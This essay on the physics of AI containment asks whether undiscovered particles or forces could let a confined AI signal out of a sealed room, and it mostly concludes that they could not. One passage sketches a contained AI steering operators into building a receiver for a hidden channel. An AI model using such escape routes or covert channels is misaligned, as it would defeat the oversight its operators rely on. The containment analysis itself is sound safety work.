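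Physicists usually give particle energies in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a potential difference of one volt. The transistors in a modern processor run at about a volt or slightly less, so an electron that crosses one gains at most about 1 eV. Chemical bonds and photons of visible light have energies of a few electronvolts. The random motion of atoms at room temperature involves about 0.025 eV.

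Colliders reach far higher energies than computers do. The Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), which ran near Geneva until 2000, collided electrons with their antiparticles, positrons, at up to 2 × 10¹¹ eV. Its successor, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), has collided protons at 1.36 × 10¹³ eV, more than ten trillion times the energy an electron gains in a transistor.

A computer's low voltage limits which particles it could make. Capping its power supply doesn't, though it does limit how strong a signal could be. A 500-watt computer uses about 3 × 10²¹ eV every second, 200 million times the energy of one LHC collision, but it spreads that energy over an enormous number of electrons. It has no part that could concentrate the energy in one of them. That would take an evacuated tube and a very high voltage, both of which a builder can leave out.

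A few events in every computer involve higher energies. Traces of uranium and thorium in the chip packaging emit alpha particles of about five million electronvolts, and cosmic-ray muons with billions of electronvolts pass through the case. However, no program can trigger or aim these events.

### Carroll's argument from effective field theory

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that we have good reason to think we completely know the laws behind everyday life, including biology, chemistry and technology. He calls these laws, which consist of the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's general relativity, the Core Theory. He regards it as an effective field theory rather than the final truth about nature, meaning that it is accurate up to a stated energy whatever the deeper laws may be.

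*The Hierarchy Problem* (2020) explains the idea with a ball rolling down a ramp. To predict the ball's motion, a physicist can ignore its atoms, special relativity and the expansion of the universe, because each would change the answer by less than the precision she needs. In particle physics, the error usually depends on the ratio *E*/Λ, where *E* is the energy of the process and Λ is the energy above which the theory needs a new description.

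A typical heavy particle changes a low-energy process by a fraction of about (*E*/Λ)². If *E* is 1 eV and Λ is 10¹² eV, that is one part in 10²⁴. The weak force is a known example. Its underlying coupling is about as strong as electromagnetism's, but the force is very feeble at low energies because its carriers have masses equivalent to 80 and 91 billion electronvolts.

Carroll's main point is that an effective field theory comes with a domain of energies and interaction strengths where it should work. By contrast, nothing in Newton's theory of gravity indicated that it would fail near the Sun. Once physicists have tested an effective field theory throughout a domain, Carroll thinks they can be confident that it will stay accurate there. The tested domain of the Core Theory covers all the energies that matter in everyday life, including a computer's.

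The weak force also shows how a suppressed effect can still be visible. It fogged Becquerel's photographic plates because it allows nuclei to decay in ways that no other force does, and each decay releases a lot of energy. Another heavy particle might likewise permit some process that the known laws forbid. Physicists have looked for such processes, including proton decay, and found that a proton's average lifetime is more than about 10³⁴ years for the decays they can detect best. A ten-kilogram computer would therefore average less than one such decay in three million years.

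Low energy alone doesn't exclude a light particle, so Carroll also relies on a property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. Suppose that a particle X can bounce off an electron:

e⁻ + X → e⁻ + X.

The same interaction then allows an electron and a positron to turn into X and its antiparticle:

e⁻ + e⁺ → X + X̄.

The coupling, or strength of interaction, between a new particle X and electrons helps determine both how much X affects them and how often colliders produce it. If X affected electrons strongly enough to disturb a computer, colliders should have produced it in large numbers, unless it was too heavy for them to make. LEP collided electrons with positrons. An X that escaped undetected would have left missing energy, but the LEP experiments found no more missing energy than the known neutrinos would carry away.

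*Feebly-Interacting Particle Searches* (Feng, 2026) maps possible particles by their mass and how strongly they interact. Light particles that interact strongly are already known, and heavy ones that interact weakly are impossible to discover. The particles worth looking for lie along the boundary between these two groups and are either heavy and strongly interacting or light and weakly interacting.

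### Three ways for a new particle to hide

A new particle may be too heavy for a computer to make, and its indirect effects would normally be tiny. Feng points out an exception involving the dark photon, a hypothetical relative of the photon. A heavy particle with both ordinary electric charge and a "dark" charge would give the dark photon a small coupling to ordinary matter, and this coupling need not shrink as the heavy particle's mass increases. A particle far beyond the LHC's range could therefore have effects at one electronvolt. But the computer would emit the dark photon, so this still requires a light dark photon that experiments have missed.

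An undiscovered particle may instead have escaped detection because it interacts very weakly, as neutrinos do. According to Feng, searches for such particles have become mainstream in recent years, partly because searches for heavy, strongly interacting ones have found nothing. Many of these searches cover masses between a million and a billion electronvolts, and an electron in a transistor has only about a millionth of the energy needed to produce even the lightest of these particles. A computer could produce only particles with masses of about an electronvolt or less. These include some types of axion and hidden photon (another name for the dark photon), which experimenters have tried to send through walls.

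Finally, a force may have too short a range. If two objects exert a force by exchanging a particle of mass *m*, the force fades rapidly beyond a distance

*λ* = *ħ* / *mc*,

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. A mass of 10¹² eV gives a range of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres, less than a thousandth of the width of a proton. A mass of 1 eV gives 0.2 micrometres. To reach one metre, the particle's mass would have to be about 2 × 10⁻⁷ eV or less.

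A short-range force could still alter how neighbouring parts of a chip affect one another, but it could not cross the room by itself. To affect anything outside, it would have to make the chip emit something else, such as radio waves or sound, and the builder's shielding against those would still work. New laws therefore threaten a containment guarantee most if they include a long-range force or a low-mass particle that can travel freely.

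### Tests of gravity at short distances

Experimenters usually look for an additional force by checking whether gravity departs from Newton's law. They write the potential energy of two masses as

*V*(*r*) = −(*Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*)(1 + *α* exp(−*r*/*λ*)).

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is the gravitational constant. The part outside the second pair of brackets is Newton's result. *λ* is the range of the added force, and *α* is its strength compared with gravity, so *α* = 1 means the two forces are equally strong at distances much shorter than *λ*.

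In *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law*, Lee, Adelberger and colleagues (2020) used a torsion balance, which measures tiny forces by how far they twist a fibre. They hung a thin platinum detector with a pattern of holes above a rotating plate with a matching pattern. As the holes moved in and out of line, the plate's gravity twisted the detector back and forth at two rates, 18 and 120 times per turn. A gold-coated foil between the detector and the plate blocked electric forces. They took measurements at separations from 3 millimetres down to 52 micrometres, less than the width of most human hairs.

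Newton's law fitted the data very well. Lee and colleagues then tried adding a force with each of 66 ranges, and none improved the fit significantly. They concluded with 95% confidence that any added force as strong as gravity must have a range below 38.6 micrometres. At one millimetre, a force with that range would add only about six parts in a trillion to the gravitational potential.

*Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) reports that the experiment by Lee and colleagues at the University of Washington and one at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China still set the tightest limits for ranges between a micrometre and a millimetre. At ranges of centimetres, experiments have limited *α* to less than one ten-thousandth.

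The limits become much looser at ranges shorter than the smallest separation an experiment reaches. By a simplified formula from Murata and colleagues, an instrument that measured gravity to 1% at 52 micrometres would limit *α* to about 30 for a range of five micrometres, but only to about 7 × 10¹⁸ for one micrometre. Other methods, including experiments that scatter slow neutrons, set tighter limits at the shortest ranges. Even so, Manley and Condos (2024) note in *Microscale torsion resonators for short-range gravity experiments* that below 100 micrometres, only centimetre-sized torsion balances have been sensitive enough to detect a force as weak as gravity. Objects heavy enough to have measurable gravity are hard to bring that close together.

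Short-range forces matter less for a sealed room than longer-range ones. The gravimeter under Cohen's room could detect the operator crouching. If a new force had a range of many metres and a hundredth of gravity's strength, his crouching would change the pull on the gravimeter by a further 4 × 10⁻¹³ metres per second squared, about 25 times too small for the best instruments to resolve. The moving weights that hid the operator's ordinary gravity would also hide this force.

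These figures apply to forces that act on mass. A force could instead depend on what an object is made of, or on electron spin, the property that makes an electron a tiny magnet. Experimenters have tested for such forces separately, for example by comparing how objects made of different metals fall in orbit.

### Limits from atomic spectra

Atoms provide a test at distances of about a ten-billionth of a metre. The test compares isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. When an electron moves between two energy levels, it absorbs or emits light at a frequency that differs slightly from one isotope to another. Most of the difference comes from the mass and size of the nucleus.

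Physicists measure this difference for two transitions in several pairs of isotopes, adjust for the nuclear masses and plot one set of results against the other. The points on this graph, called a King plot, should lie almost on a straight line. If electrons and neutrons also attracted or repelled each other by exchanging an unknown particle, each additional neutron would shift the frequencies further, and the points would generally deviate from the line. *Towards a Global Search for New Physics with Isotope Shifts* (2025) explains how to use the straightness of the line to set a limit on the particle's mass and couplings, provided that the smaller effects of known physics are negligible or can be calculated.

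The limits are still improving. *Comprehensive Inclusion of Higher-order Ca+ Isotope Shifts in the King's Plot* (2025) reports that carefully accounting for small higher-order effects in calcium ions made the limit on a new force between electrons and neutrons about ten times tighter. *Precision Isotope-Shift Measurement of the 1S0 ↔ 3P2 Transition* (2026) combines three transitions instead of two, which lets the test allow for an additional effect within known physics. It derives another limit on the product of the couplings to electrons and neutrons of a particle that would carry such a force.

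Some King plots do bend, but physicists mostly attribute this to the shapes of the nuclei and other complications of known physics. These effects make a new force harder to isolate, and *Constraints on Neutron-Electron Quantum Dark Forces* (2026) notes that the best recent measurements need careful corrections for them. The paper instead uses measurements of how neutrons scatter from electrons to set limits on forces that arise when particles exchange two unknown particles at a time.

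The electrons and nuclei in a chip are the same distances apart as those in the test atoms, so the spectroscopic limits apply directly to the chip's materials. However, the spectroscopy experiments test the forces between only a few particles at a time.

### The anomalies at the end of 2026

The case for the reach premise would be much stronger if experimenters had already seen particles behave at low energies in ways that known physics does not predict. Several results have seemed to show such behavior. Physicists express the size of a disagreement between measurement and prediction in standard deviations (σ), and they usually require at least 5σ before claiming a discovery. A large value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out an overlooked error.

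**The muon's magnetic moment.** A muon behaves like a small magnet whose strength differs from a simple prediction by a fraction called *a*, about 0.00116592. The difference arises because the muon interacts with every kind of particle that quantum theory allows, so an unknown particle would change *a* slightly. In 2021, the combined measurements from Fermilab and an earlier experiment differed from the accepted calculation by 4.2 standard deviations.

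That disagreement has gone, mainly because theorists revised the calculation. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, give these values:

- measured: 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5, in units of 10⁻¹¹;
- predicted: 116,592,033 ± 62, in the same units.

The measured and predicted values of the muon's anomalous magnetic moment differ by about 0.6σ. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes the completed Fermilab measurement, which is precise to 127 parts per billion. The prediction's uncertainty is about four times that of the measurements, so new forces or particles could still have a small effect.

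Hertzog and Hoferichter also mention a less famous conflict, between measurements made under conditions closer to those in a computer. Two groups measured the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, from the recoil of atoms absorbing light. One used caesium and the other rubidium, and their results disagree by 5.5σ. A mistake in one experiment seems the most likely cause. The photons had energies of one or two electronvolts, so the disagreement could in principle come from new physics at the energies found in a chip, but it is only about one part in a billion.

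**The X17 particle.** In 2015, physicists at the ATOMKI laboratory in Hungary reported that excited beryllium nuclei emitted more electron-positron pairs than expected at an angle of about 140 degrees. *Constraints on a Long-Lived X17 Vector Boson with FASER* (2026) gives the excess a significance of 6.8σ. One explanation is that the nucleus sometimes emits an unknown particle with a mass of 17 million electronvolts, which decays into the pair. The same group later found similar excesses in helium and carbon, and an experiment at the VNU University of Science in Vietnam found supporting evidence in beryllium.

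Other laboratories have neither confirmed the particle nor excluded it. The MEG II experiment in Switzerland repeated the beryllium test and saw no significant excess, although *Constraints on a Light Leptophilic Scalar from Dark-Sector Couplings* (2026) puts the MEG II result within 1.5σ of ATOMKI's. PADME, an experiment in Italy, tried to make the particle directly by firing positrons at a target. *Where to find X(17)?* (2026) reports a 2.5σ excess at 16.9 million electronvolts, which falls to about 1.8σ after allowing for the other masses at which a chance excess could have appeared. Chance would produce a result at least that large about 4% of the time.

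The results from ATOMKI are also hard to reconcile with one another. Physicists classify a particle partly by its spin and by how it behaves under mirror reflection. The beryllium data exclude one of the simplest combinations of these properties, the carbon data exclude another, and most of the rest conflict with some other result. A review, *The X17 Anomaly* (2026), calls the experimental situation inconclusive, and *Updated E141 constraints on a long-lived X17 vector boson* (2026) finds no consensus on the cause.

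Even if X17 exists, it would not help an AI escape containment. An electron in a transistor has about 17 million times too little energy to produce one, and any force it carried would have a range of about 10⁻¹⁴ metres. But its discovery should make us less confident that experiments would already have found anything relevant, because it would mean that a fairly light particle had affected ordinary nuclei throughout the history of nuclear physics and nobody had noticed until 2015.

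A neutron outside a nucleus decays after about 15 minutes on average, but two ways of measuring this give different answers. Some experimenters trap neutrons in a bottle and count how many remain, while others count the decay products from a passing beam of neutrons. *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays* (Silagadze, 2026) reports a bottle average of 878.4 seconds and a beam average of 888.0 seconds, a 4.6σ difference. Decay of about 1% of neutrons into something invisible could explain the gap, because bottle experiments would count those neutrons as lost but beam experiments would miss their decays.

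Most of the newer evidence favours the bottle value. The beam experiments that produced the higher average counted protons. *Improved measurements of neutron lifetime with cold neutron beam at J-PARC* (2024) reports a lifetime of 877.2 seconds, with an uncertainty of about four seconds, from a beam experiment in Japan that counts electrons instead. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) infers a lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds from the amount of helium left by the Big Bang, which also agrees with the bottle value.

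Neutron lifetimes measured by counting electrons agree with those measured by counting surviving neutrons, which leaves little room for an invisible decay and suggests a fault in the proton counts. *Detection of molecular hydrogen in a neutron beam lifetime experiment* (2025) describes one possible source of the fault: hydrogen gas in the apparatus could interfere with the trapped protons before the detector counts them.

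Even an invisible neutron decay would be of little use to a confined system, because a computer contains almost no free neutrons and nothing in it can control when one decays.

### Whether quantum field theory could fail

Carroll uses effective field theory to decide where effective field theory applies, so his argument would be weaker if quantum field theory were wrong. Castellani (2000), in *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories*, explains that the Standard Model may be the low-energy limit of a theory that isn't a field theory. There might also be no final theory, only an endless series of effective ones.

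The argument works even if the deeper theory is not a field theory. The physicist Steven Weinberg argued that any theory that obeys quantum mechanics and special relativity, and in which distant experiments don't affect one another, will look like a quantum field theory at low enough energies. Someone who thinks the framework fails in a computer therefore has to give up one of these principles at energies where physicists have tested all of them closely. For example, the measured magnetism of the electron agrees so well with theory that Hertzog and Hoferichter put the largest possible contribution from new physics at about 10⁻¹².

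Reasoning from effective theories has nevertheless failed in two well-known cases. It suggests that unknown heavy particles should make the Higgs boson much heavier than it is, and that empty space should have vastly more energy than astronomers observe. Both failures concern the values of constants, which physicists can measure and put into the theory. The theory then predicts the results of low-energy experiments accurately. Still, these cases suggest that physicists do not fully understand how high-energy and low-energy physics are related, so it would be unwise to treat the suppression by (*E*/Λ)² as a mathematical certainty.

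*Spacetime emergence* (2024) raises a more general philosophical objection to the claim that a successful theory captures everything relevant within its familiar regime. If "familiar" just means the situations in which physicists have already seen the theory work, the claim is little more than a restatement of what they have observed. We would need to know the underlying theory to say more about a low-energy regime, and nobody knows the theory that underlies the Standard Model.

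This seems right as a point about proof, but people have used the theory to predict how new devices would behave before anyone built them. *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) emphasises that effective theories make predictions that experiments can refute. Lasers and transistors worked as quantum theory implied they could, and no device running at a few electronvolts has required physicists to add a new fundamental force. That record is good inductive evidence that the theory will hold for the next device. It cannot make Carroll's conclusion an unconditional guarantee, but he claims only that we have reason to be confident.

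### Dark matter

Dark matter proves that the Core Theory is incomplete, and Feng notes that physicists know almost nothing about its mass or how strongly it interacts. Some dark matter should already be inside the box: a room of 50 cubic metres would contain about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ kilograms, roughly the mass of 20 million hydrogen atoms, by the usual estimate of its density near the Sun.

This strongly supports the incompleteness premise but is very weak evidence for reach. Its only known effect is gravity, and the gravity of 4 × 10⁻²⁰ kilograms is too weak to measure. Carroll's argument allows for particles of this sort, as long as they interact too weakly to affect everyday matter.

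But Feng's reasons for optimism about new searches are also reasons for a builder to be careful. He thinks the next breakthrough in particle physics may well be a feebly interacting particle, and that small, fairly cheap experiments could still make great progress. Searches for one class of these particles since 2018 could have recorded about 100 to 10,000 events where older searches would have expected about one. They found none, which is reassuring, but much of the range where such particles could exist remains unexplored.

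### States that nature has never prepared

Colliders test what happens when a few particles meet at high energy. A computer contains roughly 10²⁵ atoms in an artificial arrangement, and a capable AI system could put the computer's electrons into patterns that have never existed before. A critic might therefore say that Carroll's evidence comes from the wrong kind of experiment, because some law might have an effect only when matter is in a very particular state.

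Carroll replies that the known laws are local. An electron responds only to the fields at its own position, so a pattern of a billion other electrons can affect it only through the fields they produce there. Those fields are ordinary. The electric field inside a transistor reaches roughly 10⁹ volts per metre, while the field on an electron in a hydrogen atom is about 500 times as strong. If the laws are local, a new arrangement can't expose an electron to conditions that physicists haven't already tested on electrons elsewhere.

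A force that depended directly on the overall arrangement would violate locality, and Carroll recognises this possibility as a gap in his argument. No experiment has found such a force. Locality is also part of what prevents signals from travelling faster than light, so the force would require a deep change to physics. This makes it unlikely but does not rule it out.

Locality also allows arrangements to have surprising effects through the known laws, as superconductivity in ceramics showed. An arrangement can amplify a weak interaction, too. Silagadze describes superradiance, in which *N* atoms emit light in step and the peak intensity grows in proportion to *N*² rather than *N*. A million atoms could briefly be a million times brighter this way than if they emitted independently. He considered whether something similar could explain the neutron lifetime puzzle and concluded that it couldn't,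 partly because the neutrons in a trap are much too sparse.

If an unknown particle coupled feebly to electrons, a machine that moved its electrons in step might emit far more of these particles than tests on single electrons would suggest. Experiments with large objects have already tested part of this possibility. A torsion balance measures the combined pull of all the atoms in its test masses. One at the University of Washington contained nearly 10²³ electrons with their spins aligned, which is far from a natural arrangement, and it found no new force acting on spin.

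Quantum measurement is another gap in Carroll's argument. Quantum theory describes a particle as a combination of several states until someone measures it, and physicists disagree about what happens then. Collapse models propose a new law under which each combination spontaneously turns into one definite result. This would happen very rarely for single particles and very quickly for large objects, so it makes sense to look for it in unusual states of many particles.

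Collapse would also disturb matter slightly, which experiments can measure. In the standard version, with the values its inventors suggested, each proton or neutron collapses about once every 300 million years, and the disturbance heats a one-kilogram object at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts. Charged particles should also emit faint X-rays. A germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy found no excess of such X-rays, which excluded the simplest version of a model in which gravity causes the collapse. In a different kind of test, physicists in Vienna showed by 2019 that molecules of up to 2,000 atoms still behave as quantum theory predicts when they travel along two paths at once.

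These experiments have not ruled out every collapse model, so a new law in this area is still possible. It would be a poor way to send a message, though, because in these models the results of collapse are random and the heating is the same whatever program the computer runs. To signal, a system would have to influence which results occur, and no experiment has shown a way to do that.

### The Fermi paradox

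Yudkowsky's argument from the Fermi paradox relies on astronomical observations rather than experiments. If physics allowed faster-than-light travel or unlimited energy, an older civilisation would probably have discovered this and spread widely or changed its surroundings in ways we could see. Astronomers have seen no sign of such a civilisation.

This evidence is weak, as he acknowledged, because there may be no other civilisations to make the discovery. Suppose the chance that one exists in our part of the universe is *q*. Suppose also that, if one exists, we would have a 90% chance of noticing it if dramatic new physics is possible and a 30% chance if not. The chance of seeing nothing is then 1 − 0.9*q* with the new physics and 1 − 0.3*q* without it. If *q* is one half, seeing nothing lowers the probability we assign to the new physics from 10% to about 7%. If *q* is one tenth, it falls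 only to about 9.4%.

The argument also concerns discoveries, such as starships or new sources of energy, that an AI would not need in order to escape from a sealed room. The AI might need only a weakly interacting particle that passes through concrete and that a sensitive device on the other side can detect. A galaxy full of civilisations that used such particles to communicate could look empty to our telescopes.

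## Whether an undiscovered particle could carry a signal through a wall

A confined system could use a particle that passes easily through concrete only if its computer could produce the particle and something outside responded to it. The effect premise, that the system could use an unknown effect to achieve something outside the box, therefore requires a source, a receiver, and a coupling strong enough for the particle to be both produced and received. An undiscovered particle would not be on the list of carriers that Cohen and colleagues drew up for their sealed room, so the builder has to consider how much effect the particle could have outside the room.

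### The cost of passing through the wall

The absorption length *ℓ* is the distance after which about 37% of a beam remains. Suppose that a beam meets a wall of thickness *d* and then an object of thickness *t* made of the same material. The fraction of the beam that crosses the wall and stops in the object is

*f* = exp(−*d*/*ℓ*) × (1 − exp(−*t*/*ℓ*)).

If the wall and the object are each a metre thick, *f* peaks at a quarter, when the absorption length *ℓ* is about 1.4 metres. If *ℓ* is much shorter, most particles stop in the wall, and if it is much longer, most pass through the object too and *f* shrinks to about *t*/*ℓ*.

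The chance that a weakly coupled particle is absorbed and the rate at which a source emits it both generally grow with the square of the coupling *g*. The particle's effect outside the wall is therefore proportional to *g*² × *g*², or *g*⁴. Halving the coupling makes the particle four times as penetrating but reduces its effect outside to a sixteenth.

The best carrier would be a particle that interacts just strongly enough for a metre of concrete to absorb about half of the signal. But experiments would very probably have already found a light particle that interacted so strongly with ordinary matter. The remaining candidates interact far more weakly, so the *g*⁴ rule applies to them.

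### A message sent with neutrinos

Physicists have already sent a message through rock using neutrinos, which interact weakly with matter. Stancil, Adamson and colleagues did this at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, and described it in *Demonstration of Communication using Neutrinos* (2012). Every 2.2 seconds, an accelerator fired a pulse of protons, each with an energy of 1.2 × 10¹¹ eV, at a carbon target. The collisions produced short-lived particles, most of which decayed into neutrinos as they flew down a 675-metre pipe. Then 240 metres of rock stopped everything except the neutrinos. The 170-ton detector was just over a kilometre from the target.

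A pulse stood for 1 and a missing pulse for 0. Each pulse began with about 22 trillion protons, but the detector registered an average of only 0.81 events per pulse. At that average, the detector would miss a given pulse about 44% of the time (e^−0.81). The team therefore used an error-correcting code and sent the word "neutrino" repeatedly for 142 minutes. Combining two copies was enough to get about 99% of the bits right, which gave a data rate of about 0.1 bits per second.

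The rock stops only about one in a billion neutrinos of this energy because they rarely interact with matter, and the detector missed nearly all of them for the same reason. The proton beam carried about 200 kilowatts on average, so each bit took roughly two million joules, more than a 500-watt computer uses in an hour.

Longer links would take even more energy. *Interstellar communication. IV. Benchmarking information carriers* (2017) estimates that a slow neutrino link to a submarine would need 65 megawatts of power. *The Operational Resistance of Neutrinos* (2026) considers sources in the megawatt range that deliver well under a hundredth of a bit per second, or more than 100 million joules per bit. *Direct Neutrino Communication Through the Earth* (2026) points out that a detectable beam may still be unable to carry a useful message.

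No computer could use this method, because nothing in it could give a particle 10¹¹ eV.

### Proposals to signal with hidden photons and axions

Physicists have also designed transmitters for particles that may not exist. Jaeckel, Redondo and Ringwald (2009), in *Hidden Laser Communications Through Matter*, proposed using hidden photons. If these particles exist and have a small mass, light travelling through a vacuum partly turns into them and back again. The probability that a photon has converted after a distance *L* is

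*P* = 4*χ*² sin²(*m*²*L* / 4*ω*),

where *m* is the hidden photon's mass and *ω* is the photon's energy, in units where *ħ* and *c* equal 1. The mixing parameter *χ* measures how strongly the two particles mix, and so acts as the coupling. The probability can't exceed 4*χ*².

In their design, a 100-watt laser feeds a cavity up to ten metres long, where a mirror at each end reflects the light back and forth. Some of the light becomes hidden photons, which pass through the mirror. A matching cavity on the other side of the Earth turns a few of them back into light. For a hidden photon with *χ* = 2 × 10⁻⁶, Jaeckel and his co-authors calculated a capacity of 486 bits per second through the whole planet, or 0.16 bits per second without the second cavity. They concluded that more than one bit per second was possible if *χ* exceeded about 10⁻⁷, a value that experiments had not yet ruled out for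 some hidden-photon masses.

Later research has made signalling through a wall with hidden photons very unlikely. *Observing dark photon with dark matter detectors* (An, Pospelov and Pradler, 2014) showed that the Sun would produce hidden photons in abundance and that XENON10, an underground detector, would have recorded some of them. In the simplest models, *χ* multiplied by the mass must therefore be below 3 × 10⁻¹² eV for masses between 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 eV. The two hypothetical hidden photons used as examples in the 2009 proposal exceed this limit by factors of about 150 and 300. Bringing the first within the limit would cut the received power by a factor of about 500 million, because the power is proportional to *χ*⁴.

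The axion is a hypothetical particle that physicists introduced to explain a puzzle about the strong nuclear force. In a magnetic field, a photon can turn into an axion and back. *Long Distance Signaling Using Axion-like Particles* (Stancil, 2007) describes how axions or similar particles could carry a signal, using a 10-watt laser and three-metre magnets at each end. If the particles' coupling to light were above 5 × 10⁻⁸ per GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts), the link could carry one bit per second over 1,000 kilometres. According to Stancil, nobody could block or shield such a signal.

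Interest in this idea came partly from PVLAS, an Italian experiment that had reported an effect such particles might explain, but the team had withdrawn that result by the time Stancil wrote. Jaeckel and his co-authors noted that astrophysical evidence excludes the particles Stancil needed, in a way that seems hard to avoid. A later proposal, *A telecommunications system based on axion dark matter coherent transmission* (2020), considers couplings more than a thousand times weaker, but says the system might have to wait for "disruptive technologies".

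These designs matter here mainly because their receivers must be so precise. Stancil's has to match the transmitter's frequency to within a fraction of 161 cycles per second, or better than one part in a trillion, and point at the transmitter to within about two seconds of arc. No ordinary object outside a box would meet these conditions by accident. Someone would have to build the receiver, and the confined system would first have to get the instructions to them.

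A contained AI system might use its permitted output to get people to build a detector for such a particle, for example by recommending it as an instrument for some other purpose. An operator who builds whatever the system suggests therefore makes a hidden channel more likely to be usable. She can reduce this risk, without knowing any new physics, by not placing devices the system designed near the box.

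### Light through a wall

The same principle lets physicists look for these particles. In a light-shining-through-a-wall experiment, they point a laser at an opaque wall and look for light on the other side. If a photon turns into a weakly interacting particle before the wall and back into a photon after it, the detector registers light that seems to have come through the wall.

Known physics already allows a signal to cross a wall in principle. Redondo and Ringwald (2010), in *Light shining through walls*, explain that a photon could cross as a graviton (the expected quantum of gravity) or as a pair of neutrinos, but that both processes are far too rare to observe. Any light detected on the far side would therefore be a sign of a new particle, if the experimenters could rule out an ordinary leak.

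The most sensitive optical experiment of this type is ALPS II, in a former accelerator tunnel at the DESY laboratory in Hamburg. Brotherton, Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Any Light Particle Searches with ALPS II*, report its first results, from data taken between February and May 2024. A 25-watt infrared laser shone through a string of 12 superconducting magnets that was more than 100 metres long. A second string of magnets beyond the wall had a mirrored cavity that would strengthen any reappearing light about 7,000 times, provided the laser's frequency matched the cavity's very precisely.

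The experiment found no new particle. For axion-like particles with masses below about 10⁻⁴ eV, it set an upper limit on the coupling of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per GeV, more than 20 times tighter than in previous experiments of this kind. This limit is about 33 times below the coupling in Stancil's design. In this mass range, a coupling at the limit would reduce his received power by a factor of about a million. For hidden photons, the limit on *χ* is 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ at the masses where the experiment is most sensitive.

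The detector picked up some light, but Brotherton and colleagues think it was probably laser light that had found a way around the wall. It covered a range of frequencies, while light from a new particle would have had exactly the laser's frequency. Its power was a few times 10⁻²² watts, or roughly a hundred photons a day, about 10²³ times weaker than the laser. Even so, the team had tried hard to make the wall light-tight, and they found an ordinary leak but no signal from a new particle.

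In *Any Light Particle Searches with ALPS II* (2026), Spector, Brotherton and colleagues expect an upgrade to make the experiment about 10,000 times more sensitive to the probability of conversion, or a hundred times more sensitive to *χ*. According to *The COSMIC WISPers White Paper* (2026), the next run should begin in 2027, and the team hopes to reach full design sensitivity in 2028.

### Photons per day behind the wall

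These limits put a number on how much light a hidden photon could carry through a wall. The ALPS II laser emits about 1.3 × 10²⁰ photons per second, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ per day. Each one has to convert twice, with a probability of at most 4*χ*² each time, so the greatest number that could reappear in a day is

*N* = 1.2 × 10²⁵ × 16*χ*⁴.

At the ALPS II limit, *χ* = 2 × 10⁻⁷, this gives 0.3 photons per day. The solar limit is stricter. For a mass of 10⁻⁴ eV, close to where ALPS II is most sensitive, it caps *χ* at 3 × 10⁻⁸. At that value, the laser would get one photon through the wall about every 18 years. A cavity like the one at ALPS II would raise the rate to about one per day.

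| Mixing parameter *χ* | Photons per day, no cavity | Photons per day, with receiving cavity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ (an example in the 2009 proposal) | 3,000 | 20 million |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ (ALPS II limit) | 0.3 | 2,000 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁸ (solar limit at 10⁻⁴ eV) | 0.00015 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹³ (mixing through gravity alone) | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | 10⁻²² |

The last row uses an estimate from *The Dark Photon* (Caputo and Essig, 2026) of how much the two kinds of photon would mix if gravity were their only link. Such a hidden photon could exist and no experiment would have a realistic chance of finding it, but it would also be useless for sending a message.

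Spector and colleagues write that a detector could sense light arriving at around one photon per day. But sending even a short word this way would take weeks, using a 25-watt laser, more than 100 metres of vacuum on each side of the wall and a receiver tuned to the laser.

### A computer as the transmitter

A computer may use 20 times as much power as that laser, but it is a far worse source. Nearly all of its power becomes heat, and its hot parts give off infrared photons in every direction and at many frequencies. Something also usually absorbs these photons within a short distance *L*, which makes the sine term in the formula for *P* tiny because the light has too little time to convert.

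Suppose, very generously, that a 500-watt computer emitted all its power as infrared photons of 0.1 eV, and that each travelled one centimetre before hitting the case. For the same hidden photon, with a mass of 10⁻⁴ eV and *χ* = 3 × 10⁻⁸, each infrared photon's chance of converting is about 6 × 10⁻²¹, so the computer would emit about 180 hidden photons per second. Roughly one every two seconds would enter a receiver with a one-square-metre opening five metres away. Even if the receiver had a 12-metre vacuum tube in which they could turn back into light, only one photon would appear every 15 million years. A resonant cavity would add little, because it responds only to a narrow band of frequencies.

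*Ghost Imaging of Dark Particles* (2020) gives a more general reason why such sources are weak. As the ratio of a hidden photon's mass to its energy falls, its effective coupling to an electric current falls at least in proportion. A hidden photon that is very light for its energy is therefore hard to make, even if *χ* is not especially small.

The processor's clock is a more serious candidate. Its regular signal keeps the circuits in step, usually at a few billion cycles per second, and a tuned receiver needs that regularity. *New Exclusion Limit for Dark Photons from an SRF Cavity-Based Search* (Romanenko, Harnik and colleagues, 2023) describes a test at a similar frequency, 1.3 billion cycles per second. The experiment used two superconducting cavities, one powered and one empty, and found no sign of hidden photons crossing between them. It excluded values of *χ* as low as 1.6 × 10⁻⁹.

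A rough ceiling on the power that such a cavity could collect from a clock is

*P*ᵣ = *χ*⁴*QP*꜀,

where *P*꜀ is the power the clock radiates and *Q* is the cavity's quality factor, which measures how long it can store energy. Take a clock that radiates a milliwatt and a cavity with a *Q* of ten billion. At the limit that Romanenko and colleagues found, the cavity would collect at most about 7 × 10⁻²⁹ watts. If the receiver is at two degrees above absolute zero, thermal noise sets a minimum of about 2 × 10⁻²³ joules for each bit, so the channel could carry at most about 0.3 bits per day. This ignores any loss with distance, which would reduce the rate much further.

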